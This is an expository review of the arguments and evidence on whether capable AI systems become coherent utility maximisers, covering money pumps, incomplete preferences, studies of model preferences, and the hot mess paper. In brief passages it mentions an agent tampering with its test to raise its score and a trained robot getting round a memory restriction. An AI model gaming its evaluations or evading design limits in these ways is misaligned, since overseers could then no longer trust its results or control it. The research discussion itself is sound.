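An agent that follows the rule never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the rule forbids an option because it is worse than A, which the agent gave up earlier, and the only remaining option is worse still. By transitivity, that option is also worse than A. Everything available after giving up A was therefore worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

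The money pump for cyclical preferences is harder to escape, because the agent prefers each swap to keeping what it has, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences is only permitted to make the losing swaps. Thornley's point also matters for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness. The complete class theorem connects avoiding needless losses with maximising expected utility, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the broader claim that only maximisers are safe from exploitation to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness.

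Petersen (2023) gives a more general version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent considers whole plans and sets aside those its preferences rule out. If several remain, it may pick any that was not strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another remaining plan. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule while reasoning backwards from the possible endings will avoid sure losses and missed gains, even when chance affects what happens.

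Petersen argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not gradually fill them in and become an ordinary maximiser. One example is a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have chosen the water. The question is harder when the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead. For a class of such cases without chance events, Petersen proves that some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent faces.

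The preferences of such an agent would be hard to infer from its behavior. In the example, it refuses to swap the album for the egg if it has already given up the egg plus the dollar, but might agree if it had started with the album. An observer who saw only the refusal would wrongly conclude that it preferred the album. Gaps in preferences may also be useful to designers, since Thornley has proposed using them to build agents that accept being shut down.

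Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to remove them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. The relevant utilities are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can get stuck with mushroom because John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could agree to let each switch through with some probability. John loses 1 and David gains 2 from the first switch, while David loses 1 and John gains 2 from the second. If the probabilities make the two switches equally common, anchovy comes up as often as before, but some of the mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Each mushroom pizza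 replaced by pepperoni leaves both of them better off by 1. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences could make a similar bargain with itself, and its preferences would then be complete.

The argument depends on how the agent chooses. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two parties in their bargain ignore the future when trading but plan ahead when making the agreement, and that the bargain may fail if the two expect different offers. A planner following Petersen's rule would compare whole sequences of trades from the start, so it would not settle for mushroom if it could foresee a better plan, and it could make the gain without completing its preferences.

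Gaps in an agent's preferences cause another problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent values apples and oranges but cannot trade one off against the other. It can have 9 of each for certain, or toss a coin for either 20 apples or 20 oranges. The toss gives more of both fruits on average, 10 of each, so the agent takes it. Yet it prefers neither 20 apples nor 20 oranges to 9 of each, because either result leaves it with none of the other fruit. It has knowingly chosen a gamble with no possible result that it prefers to the certain option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, with a rich enough set of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both the independence axiom and a principle forbidding choices like this one. An agent with gaps must therefore violate one of these two plausible principles, though it can still protect itself against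 sure losses.

Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent can avoid sure losses without becoming an expected utility maximiser. Their work does not establish that advanced systems will have gaps in their preferences, or that developers who train for results will leave those gaps in place.

### When consistency is worth its price

Even an agent that could become a perfect expected utility maximiser might be better off not becoming one. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that behaving like such a maximiser can have considerable downsides and only limited benefits.

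Maximising expected utility can take an impractical amount of computation. A robot that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. Evaluating a billion of them per second would take over 3,000 years, and real environments add chance events at every step. An agent with limited time can satisfy the axioms with less computation by adopting an easier goal. For example, the delivery robot could care only about taking the long road. It would then be perfectly consistent but worse at making deliveries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses this kind of trade-off to argue that maximising expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources.

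The money pump proves that an inconsistent agent can lose money, but the pressure to become consistent depends on the expected loss. That depends partly on how often inconsistency causes losses, which is Bostrom's point about clever bookmakers. Suppose a trader who notices the agent's cycle appears once every 1,000 days and takes $3. The agent loses an average of 0.3 cents per day, so if finding and fixing the problem costs $5, the repair takes over four years to pay for itself. If such a trader appeared every hour, the repair would pay for itself within two hours.

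AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists what would have to be true for an agent to make its own preferences consistent. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is difficult if it is spread across many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make fixing the inconsistency a priority. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to become consistent, rather than decide that because the trades were good, losing the money must be good too. It must also be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure toward consistency exists but may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

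Human behaviour is some evidence for that view. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people violate the independence axiom. In the usual version, many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but then choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

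No utility function is consistent with both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 × the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the opposite. People with such preferences have survived and prospered for hundreds of thousands of years. Grace warns against inferring too much from this, because designers have built computers that quickly did things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer.

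### The convergent rationality thesis

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Krueger named the idea that systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, and doubted its strong form. Krueger begins with an ordinary program that learns from labelled examples. Suppose it sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and a tenth of them are too blurred for anyone to do better than guess. Its expected score is then at most 95 per cent. If the test contained only photographs of cats, the program could score 100 per cent by always answering "cat".

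An agent whose goal was accuracy would replace the test photographs if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs do not seem to pursue such solutions even when they could. One can describe such a program as ignorant of the strategy, indifferent to it, or irrationally blind to it because of its design. According to the strong form of the thesis, a program with enough capacity and pressure to improve would eventually overcome this blindness and start tampering with the test.

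Krueger suspects that this is wrong, and conjectures that an imperfectly rational agent may try to become more rational but be unable to cross certain limits. By analogy, starting from 1 and repeatedly adding 1 gives ever larger numbers but never reaches ω, the first infinite number. Adding 1 gives ω + 1 only if one starts at ω. Similarly, an agent might need a certain kind of rationality before it could see why that kind is worth having.

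Decision theory offers a possible example. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action only by what it would cause. Some researchers think such an agent would want to switch to updateless decision theory, under which it would follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. The agent has a reason to honour commitments from now on, because a reputation for doing so will have good effects, but it has no such reason to act as though it had made commitments before it switched. As Krueger understands it, the agent therefore cannot complete the switch.

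The thesis that growing capability pushes an AI toward rationality is still imprecise. Krueger says that rationality probably has more than one dimension and that the thesis needs to be split into several versions. But the cat-and-dog program illustrates the central disagreement, since making it better at recognising cats would not obviously give it a preference about how the test is composed.

### What could supply the pressure

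Self-modification is the route Omohundro had in mind. A commenter on Krueger's post illustrates it with an agent that is rational except that its designers made it permanently certain that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime. If the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in this belief, because it thinks any intelligent system would discover that 51 is prime. The successor does the division and gets the right answer, which corrects a mistake the agent could not see.

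An agent that makes an arithmetic mistake can correct it by building a successor only if it lets the successor reach its own conclusions. If it first tests the successor on arithmetic and scraps any design whose answers differ from its own, the mistake will survive. Flaws in the standards an agent uses to judge improvements will survive in the same way, which fits Krueger's conjecture. Self-modification will probably repair some kinds of irrationality and preserve others.

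Competition can select among agents whether or not they notice their own faults. Levine argues that agents that pay to trade around cycles end up poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that behave as though they were maximising something. Krueger considers this a fairly weak argument, because real environments are complicated, information is limited, and humans succeed despite seeming highly irrational. However, Krueger also thinks that random variation and selection could take systems past limits that no agent would cross by improving itself. Selection does not favour consistency for its own sake, so an agent that consistently pursues a useless goal may lose to one that is often inconsistent but good at acquiring resources.

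Designers can try to prevent some kinds of rationality, for instance by building agents that ignore the distant future or by limiting what they can remember. Krueger worries that these limits could fail unexpectedly. Commenters on the post recalled that OpenAI had trained a simulated robot with no internal memory, and believed the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. Memory was useful for the task, so training produced a way around the restriction without the robot redesigning itself.

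A related argument is that training on complex tasks may produce an "inner optimiser", a part of the system that searches for ways to achieve some goal, even if nobody designed one. On this view, such a search can be the simplest solution to a hard enough problem, and so the easiest for training to find. Krueger thinks this is broadly correct. This is the most direct argument for convergence in systems whose makers did not intend them to be agents.

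Developers also deliberately make systems goal-directed. Krueger separates this from the convergent rationality thesis but regards it as a larger source of risk. Shah, commenting on the same post, thought advanced systems will probably tend to be goal-directed, though not because of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Shah's reason was that people want to achieve things, and goal-directed systems are the kind they know how to build for that purpose. Shah's counterexample was Google Maps, which finds good routes without pursuing a goal of its own. Shah and Grace disagree less about where AI is heading than about whether the coherence arguments explain it.

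Levine points out that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, builds an objective into training by scoring actions with a numerical reward. AI agents can also complete longer tasks than before. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Levine reports that the time horizon on a set of software tasks doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and faster recently, reaching about 16 hours in May 2026. Levine cautions that this measure only tracks behaviour on benchmark tasks and doesn't settle what a goal or a belief is.

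Long tasks penalise some inconsistencies far more reliably than traders do. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance at each step of switching to a conflicting aim and never recovering. It would complete about 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but fewer than 1 per cent of 500-step tasks. Real systems can notice and correct errors, so the penalty is less extreme, but training for long tasks still rewards steadier aims and better recovery.

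Training rewards success on the scored tasks, not having a stable goal in all situations. Levine notes that an agent trained to earn a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal in new circumstances. A system could pursue each task steadily for days and still have conflicting preferences about matters that never affected its score.

### The premises that the theorems leave out

The strong claim is that sufficiently capable systems will become expected utility maximisers with goals that reach across everything they do. Besides the theorems, it needs several premises about the systems and their surroundings:

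1. The system has preferences, and they concern outcomes in the world instead of the exact history of its own actions.
2. Its preferences are complete, or something gives it sufficient reason to complete them.
3. Its inconsistencies cost more than removing them would.
4. Self-modification, training or competition can remove them, without stopping at limits like those that Krueger suspects.
5. The result is one consistent set of preferences across all situations, not just steady behaviour on the tasks that developers score.

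The first premise is plausible for systems that developers train to bring about results. Training on long tasks also supports the third and fourth premises where inconsistency lowers the score. The second is much weaker, because an agent can avoid sure losses without it, and success on long tasks falls well short of establishing the fifth. We can reasonably expect more capable agents to waste less effort on the work they are trained for, and this expectation doesn't depend on any of the theorems. Whether their preferences are also consistent outside that work is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to test on current models.

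## How consistent are the preferences of current models?

Researchers study a language model's preferences by asking it which of two outcomes it prefers, for thousands of pairs. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked ten times, because a model may not give the same answer every time.

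The next step is to fit a utility function to the answers. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation around it, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If they are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, it should choose the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fit the utilities to most of the answers and check whether they also predict the rest. If a model chose at random, the predictions would be right about half the time.

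Mazeika and colleagues found that as models got larger, the predictions became more accurate and cycles became rarer. Random choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise choices are cycles. The largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the gamble's expected utility. These results fit the thesis of convergent rationality, at least for answers to questions.

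The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively a model chose between two outcomes, but a model that cannot rank them has no way to show it when it must answer "A" or "B". For example, when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and counting such answers as ties made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

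However, the preferential gaps that Thornley described could produce the same answers. Raising the $3,000 slightly, like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg, would help distinguish a gap from indifference. The fitted utility function assigns the options equal utility in both cases, so a good fit does not show that a model's preferences are complete.

### Could any utility function explain the choices?

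When a fitted utility function gets some choices wrong, the errors might be noise, or a different function might have done better. A revealed-preference test avoids this problem by asking whether any utility function at all could have produced a finite set of choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models. In the standard test, an agent spends a budget several times at different prices. Suppose a model does a household's shopping for two weeks:

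| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What it buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

In week 1, the model could have bought the other basket and had $2 left over, so it seems to prefer the basket with more bread. In week 2, its choice implies the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of food is consistent with both choices.

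The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of choices contains no contradiction of this kind, whether direct or through a chain of comparisons, some such utility function explains all of them. A model that passes has therefore met every requirement that utility maximisation places on those choices. A score also measures how badly a model fails. In the example, the contradiction disappears if we count a basket as a real alternative only when it costs less than 80 per cent of the budget, so the score is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

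According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this kind of test in 2023, with problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The problems involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so the model had few opportunities to contradict itself. Andrews also cites a 2025 experiment in which telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices substantially less consistent. Andrews recommends testing one role at a time, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. That is sensible for a test, but a model could then pass in every role without having one set of preferences across all of them.

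### Which axioms models violate

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately:

- For completeness, they swapped the order of two options and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or could not decide.
- For transitivity, they took sets of three options, including moral dilemmas, and looked for cycles.
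- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent agent should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
- For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the model's choice reversed.

Models met the requirements of rationality more often when they reasoned in writing before answering, across several model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without this reasoning often fail even basic requirements. But the prompt in the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise the model's monetary gain. Higher scores on those tests may therefore reflect better arithmetic in following that instruction, rather than the model's own preferences being more consistent.

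A model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. Context can also change a model's preferences drastically. Qwen3-4B normally took gambles when their expected value was higher than the sure amount, but it almost never gambled when the prompt told it to act afraid.

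*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested what models choose without deliberation. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with stated expected returns and levels of risk, answering with a single letter. A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) by the Boltzmann rule, with an internal score for each token in place of utility. The rationality parameter is 1 divided by the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. For the seven models whose internals are public, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores to see how strongly each model favoured each letter.

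| Condition | What it requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | No sudden jumps in preference as a portfolio gradually changes | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | No cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

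Every model scored at least 0.957 on transitivity except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. The models did much worse on the last two conditions. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, where a score of 0.1 corresponds to choosing one of two identical portfolios 95 per cent of the time because of its label or position. The final condition differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries. A score of 0.5 on this condition corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. For example, a model that chose A over B 75 per cent of the time might do so 90 per cent of the time after an option that nobody should want was added.

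Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring an option for its position does no harm when the options are identical. They also averaged over both orders before scoring transitivity, as Mazeika and colleagues did before fitting utilities. Averaging is a reasonable way to find a model's underlying ranking, but a model in ordinary use is given the options in only one order. That order will rarely matter if the model strongly favours one option, but when the options are close it may decide the outcome, and a forecast based on the averaged ranking will be unreliable.

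Changes in wording seem to matter less than changes in order. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels of their questions, the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated. They did not report this check for other models. Andrews also cites later stress tests from 2026 that found "substantial residual incoherence" in models' preferences.

Some of these inconsistencies can cost money. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who observed that money pumps can exploit language models' intransitive preferences and that Dutch books can exploit their inconsistent probabilities. Tak and colleagues found a pattern that would allow an even simpler pump. They asked models for the most they would pay for items such as a mug and the least they would accept to sell them. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for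 it, but every model tested asked less on average. A model that paid $10 for a mug and sold it back for $8 would lose $2 each time. However, the models only quoted prices, and a model that kept track of its money might detect the loss.

Developers can train some of these faults away. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk chosen in advance, and its later choices closely matched each one. Its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to more than 0.98. Its score for ignoring irrelevant alternatives rose slightly with one attitude but fell from 0.92 to 0.80 with the other. The training covered only portfolio choices, so the results don't show whether consistency would spread to other decisions.

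### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

A consistent ranking of outcomes could be a goal that guides a model's actions, or just a regularity in how it answers questions about preferences. To find out which, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when the work would bring about an outcome they rank highly.

They began by measuring the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. Three domains concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies. Each domain had between 136 and 168 outcomes, and a model typically answered about 9,100 questions per domain. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94 per cent, and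 the lowest accuracy for any model in any domain was 89 per cent.

Two features of the design weaken the 94 per cent figure as evidence of consistent preferences. In many comparisons in the first three domains, the outcomes differed in how many lives were saved as well as whose, so a model could often choose consistently just by favouring the larger number. Zhou and Ackerman also fitted a separate utility function for each domain, so the figure does not show that a model could consistently weigh a policy against a number of lives.

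The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three other language models, which did not know what the sponsor had promised, judged which piece was better in each of 8,400 comparisons.

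Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could tell.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt gave the better work | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to make a great effort | Does not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
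| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to make an effort clearly helped in 25 of them. It also made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

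The models could have done better, since prompts that called for effort easily beat ordinary prompts, but prompts that promised preferred outcomes did not. Larger gaps in utility had no more effect than small ones, so the stakes were not simply too similar. Even the promise of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help either. In a separate check on programming problems, the models solved 57.7 per cent when the promised outcome was one they ranked high, 59.5 per cent when they ranked it low, and 57.3 per cent with no incentive.

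More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in ties, which Zhou and Ackerman left out of the percentages. A small effect is still possible, particularly for grant abstracts, where the preferred outcome won 53.8 per cent of the time. But an effect close to that of asking for more effort is very unlikely.

### Why the preferences had no effect

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods of measuring preferences do not find desires that motivate a model as an animal's desires would, so a disturbing ranking is not necessarily a safety concern. Another possible explanation for their results is that the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, since the incentive was only a sentence in a prompt. Promising harmful outcomes made the work worse, which is some evidence against this. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid those outcomes, so the drop in quality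 could be a mild form of refusal instead of a response to expected consequences.

Alternatively, the models may have these preferences but have learned not to let them affect their work, much as a doctor may like some patients more than others but treat them all equally well. Or they may not have connected their essays to the outcomes they prefer. To act on its ranking, a model has to recognize that a better essay makes the preferred outcome more likely, and then write one. Carlsmith's argument depends on a similar step, from having a reason to seek power to actually seeking it. The models that reasoned before writing their essays had a chance to make the connection, but reasoning first made no difference.

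An analyst can learn from this result without choosing between these explanations. The rankings predicted answers to further questions very well, but were hardly better than a coin toss at predicting which piece of work would be better. If goal-directedness means how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour, then highly consistent answers are weak evidence of goals that guide a model's actions when it does the work.

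The experiment does not show that the models lack goals. It covered only four kinds of outcome, all remote from the task, while training mostly rewards models for completing tasks and following instructions. If a model has goals that guide its actions, they may well concern completing tasks and following instructions, which would fit the models' strong response to a call for effort.

Models' stated preferences seem to carry over when the task is itself a choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's preferences could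 therefore do harm if it allocates aid or advises the people who do, even if they never make it try harder at a task. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's answers implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which would matter a great deal in such a role.

It is less clear what to expect from stronger systems. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, because of the cost. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent as models scaled. The influence of preferences on effort might grow too. A more demanding test would give an agent real control over some outcome during a long task, and measure how much task performance it gives up to get the outcome it ranks higher.

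## Do capable models fail systematically or erratically?

A systematic failure recurs in the same direction when a system repeats a task, as when a delivery robot drives to the same wrong address every night. If the robot instead ended up somewhere different each night, its failure would be erratic, varying between attempts and serving no consistent goal. The classic arguments about AI risk mostly concern systematic failure, because a machine has to work consistently toward the same end to accumulate power. If capable systems fail erratically, the results may look more like industrial accidents.

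### The hot mess conjecture

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and often sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time did something unexpected, the behavior was ill-conceived and often depended on small details of the prompt or on the random seed. It almost never reflected some other clear goal. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

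To test the conjecture, Sohl-Dickstein recruited fourteen scientists, one of whom filled two roles. Four listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the scientists the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent with the other group.

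The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined several questions: whether an entity seems to optimise a single utility function, whether it has a consistent set of goals, and whether it avoids undermining itself. A large company might not seem to optimise a single utility function but still avoid undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may fail to understand cleverer entities. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that make no sense to a human observer.

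Even if the conjecture is right, more intelligent systems are not necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly a system's raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If raw capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the system becomes four times as effective.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and asked for experiments on actual behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that included Sohl-Dickstein, ran some on language models. They used a standard equation from statistics:

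error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all its error comes from variance.

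Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts, or variance divided by error. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and asked it each question at least 30 times, with a different random seed each time. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

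| Task | What the model does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Choosing the right option, or giving it a high probability |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 real software problems | Passing the unit tests, which are automatic checks on the code |
| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about its own attitudes, such as to being disconnected | Giving the answer that the designers consider safe |
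| Synthetic optimiser | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl | Finishing close to that point |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues chose these tasks because bias can be defined only relative to a target. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied.

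### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with how long a model reasoned about a question, or how many actions it took, across the models and benchmarks. Questions that took more reasoning or actions were also harder, so the team then compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

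Longer reasoning may accompany erratic errors without causing them. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A more likely explanation for the association is that models both reason longer and answer less consistently when they are uncertain. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible.

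The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their accuracy rose at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

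The synthetic optimiser addressed the question of what a model learns first, the right target or the ability to pursue it reliably. The task was to reach the lowest point of

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets how sharply the bowl curves in each of four dimensions. A hand-written program produced 20,000 paths towards the bottom in small steps of fixed length. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each step from the current position. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each then had to make 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

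Larger transformers finished closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it over a long sequence of actions. Unlike in the other experiments, however, the variance came from using different starting points. These transformers always chose the most probable digit, so the same starting point always led to the same result. The smaller transformers also varied less, partly because they got stuck.

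Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as expected in theory. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.01. Total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. Averaging works for exam questions, but agents often cannot retry actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

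### What a change in accuracy would do by itself

Error-incoherence depends partly on how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model passes a test with probability p, where a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and the target is 1.

1. The model misses the target by 1 whenever it fails, so its average squared error is 1 − p.
2. Its average score is p, which falls short of the target by 1 − p, so its squared bias is (1 − p)².
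3. The variance is the remainder, p(1 − p).
4. Error-incoherence is therefore p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single pass-or-fail item, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 even if it always fails in exactly the same way, perhaps by deleting the test, because a pass-or-fail result does not record how the model failed.

Multiple-choice questions provide a little more information. Suppose a model picks the right one of four options 40 per cent of the time. If we score each option by squared error, its error-incoherence is 0.4 when its wrong answers are all the same option and 0.6 when they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a measure based on logarithms instead of squares for these questions, so their figures would differ. They report similar patterns with both measures.

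If accuracy alone were changing, error-incoherence should rise and fall with it. Most of the results do not fit that pattern.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Error-incoherence | Could accuracy alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that take longer reasoning | Lower | Higher | No, it predicts a fall |
| Longer attempts at the same question | Similar | Much higher | No, it predicts little change |
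| Larger reasoning budgets | Higher | Slightly lower for most models | No, it predicts a rise |
| Larger models on easy questions | Higher | Lower | No, it predicts a rise |
| Larger models on the hardest questions | Higher | Level or higher | Yes |

Accuracy could explain the result closest to the hot mess conjecture. A small model that nearly always fails a hard question is consistent, while a larger model that sometimes succeeds will have higher error-incoherence, even if its goals and self-control are no different. Accuracy may also explain part of one result on length, o3-mini's steep rise in error-incoherence on SWE-bench, because the model fully solved a larger share of tasks when it took more actions.

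Error-incoherence also depends on how a model's failures are spread across items. At 50% accuracy, it is 0 if the model always passes the same half of the items and 0.5 if it passes every item half the time. The results on length therefore probably reflect a real difference in how failures are distributed. On tasks that take a model little reasoning, its failures tend to be on items it reliably gets wrong, while on longer tasks they are more often on items it could have got right.

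### The dispute over the paper

The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, and its successor has 0.001 and 0.01. Error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.91, even though both kinds of error are much smaller. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0.

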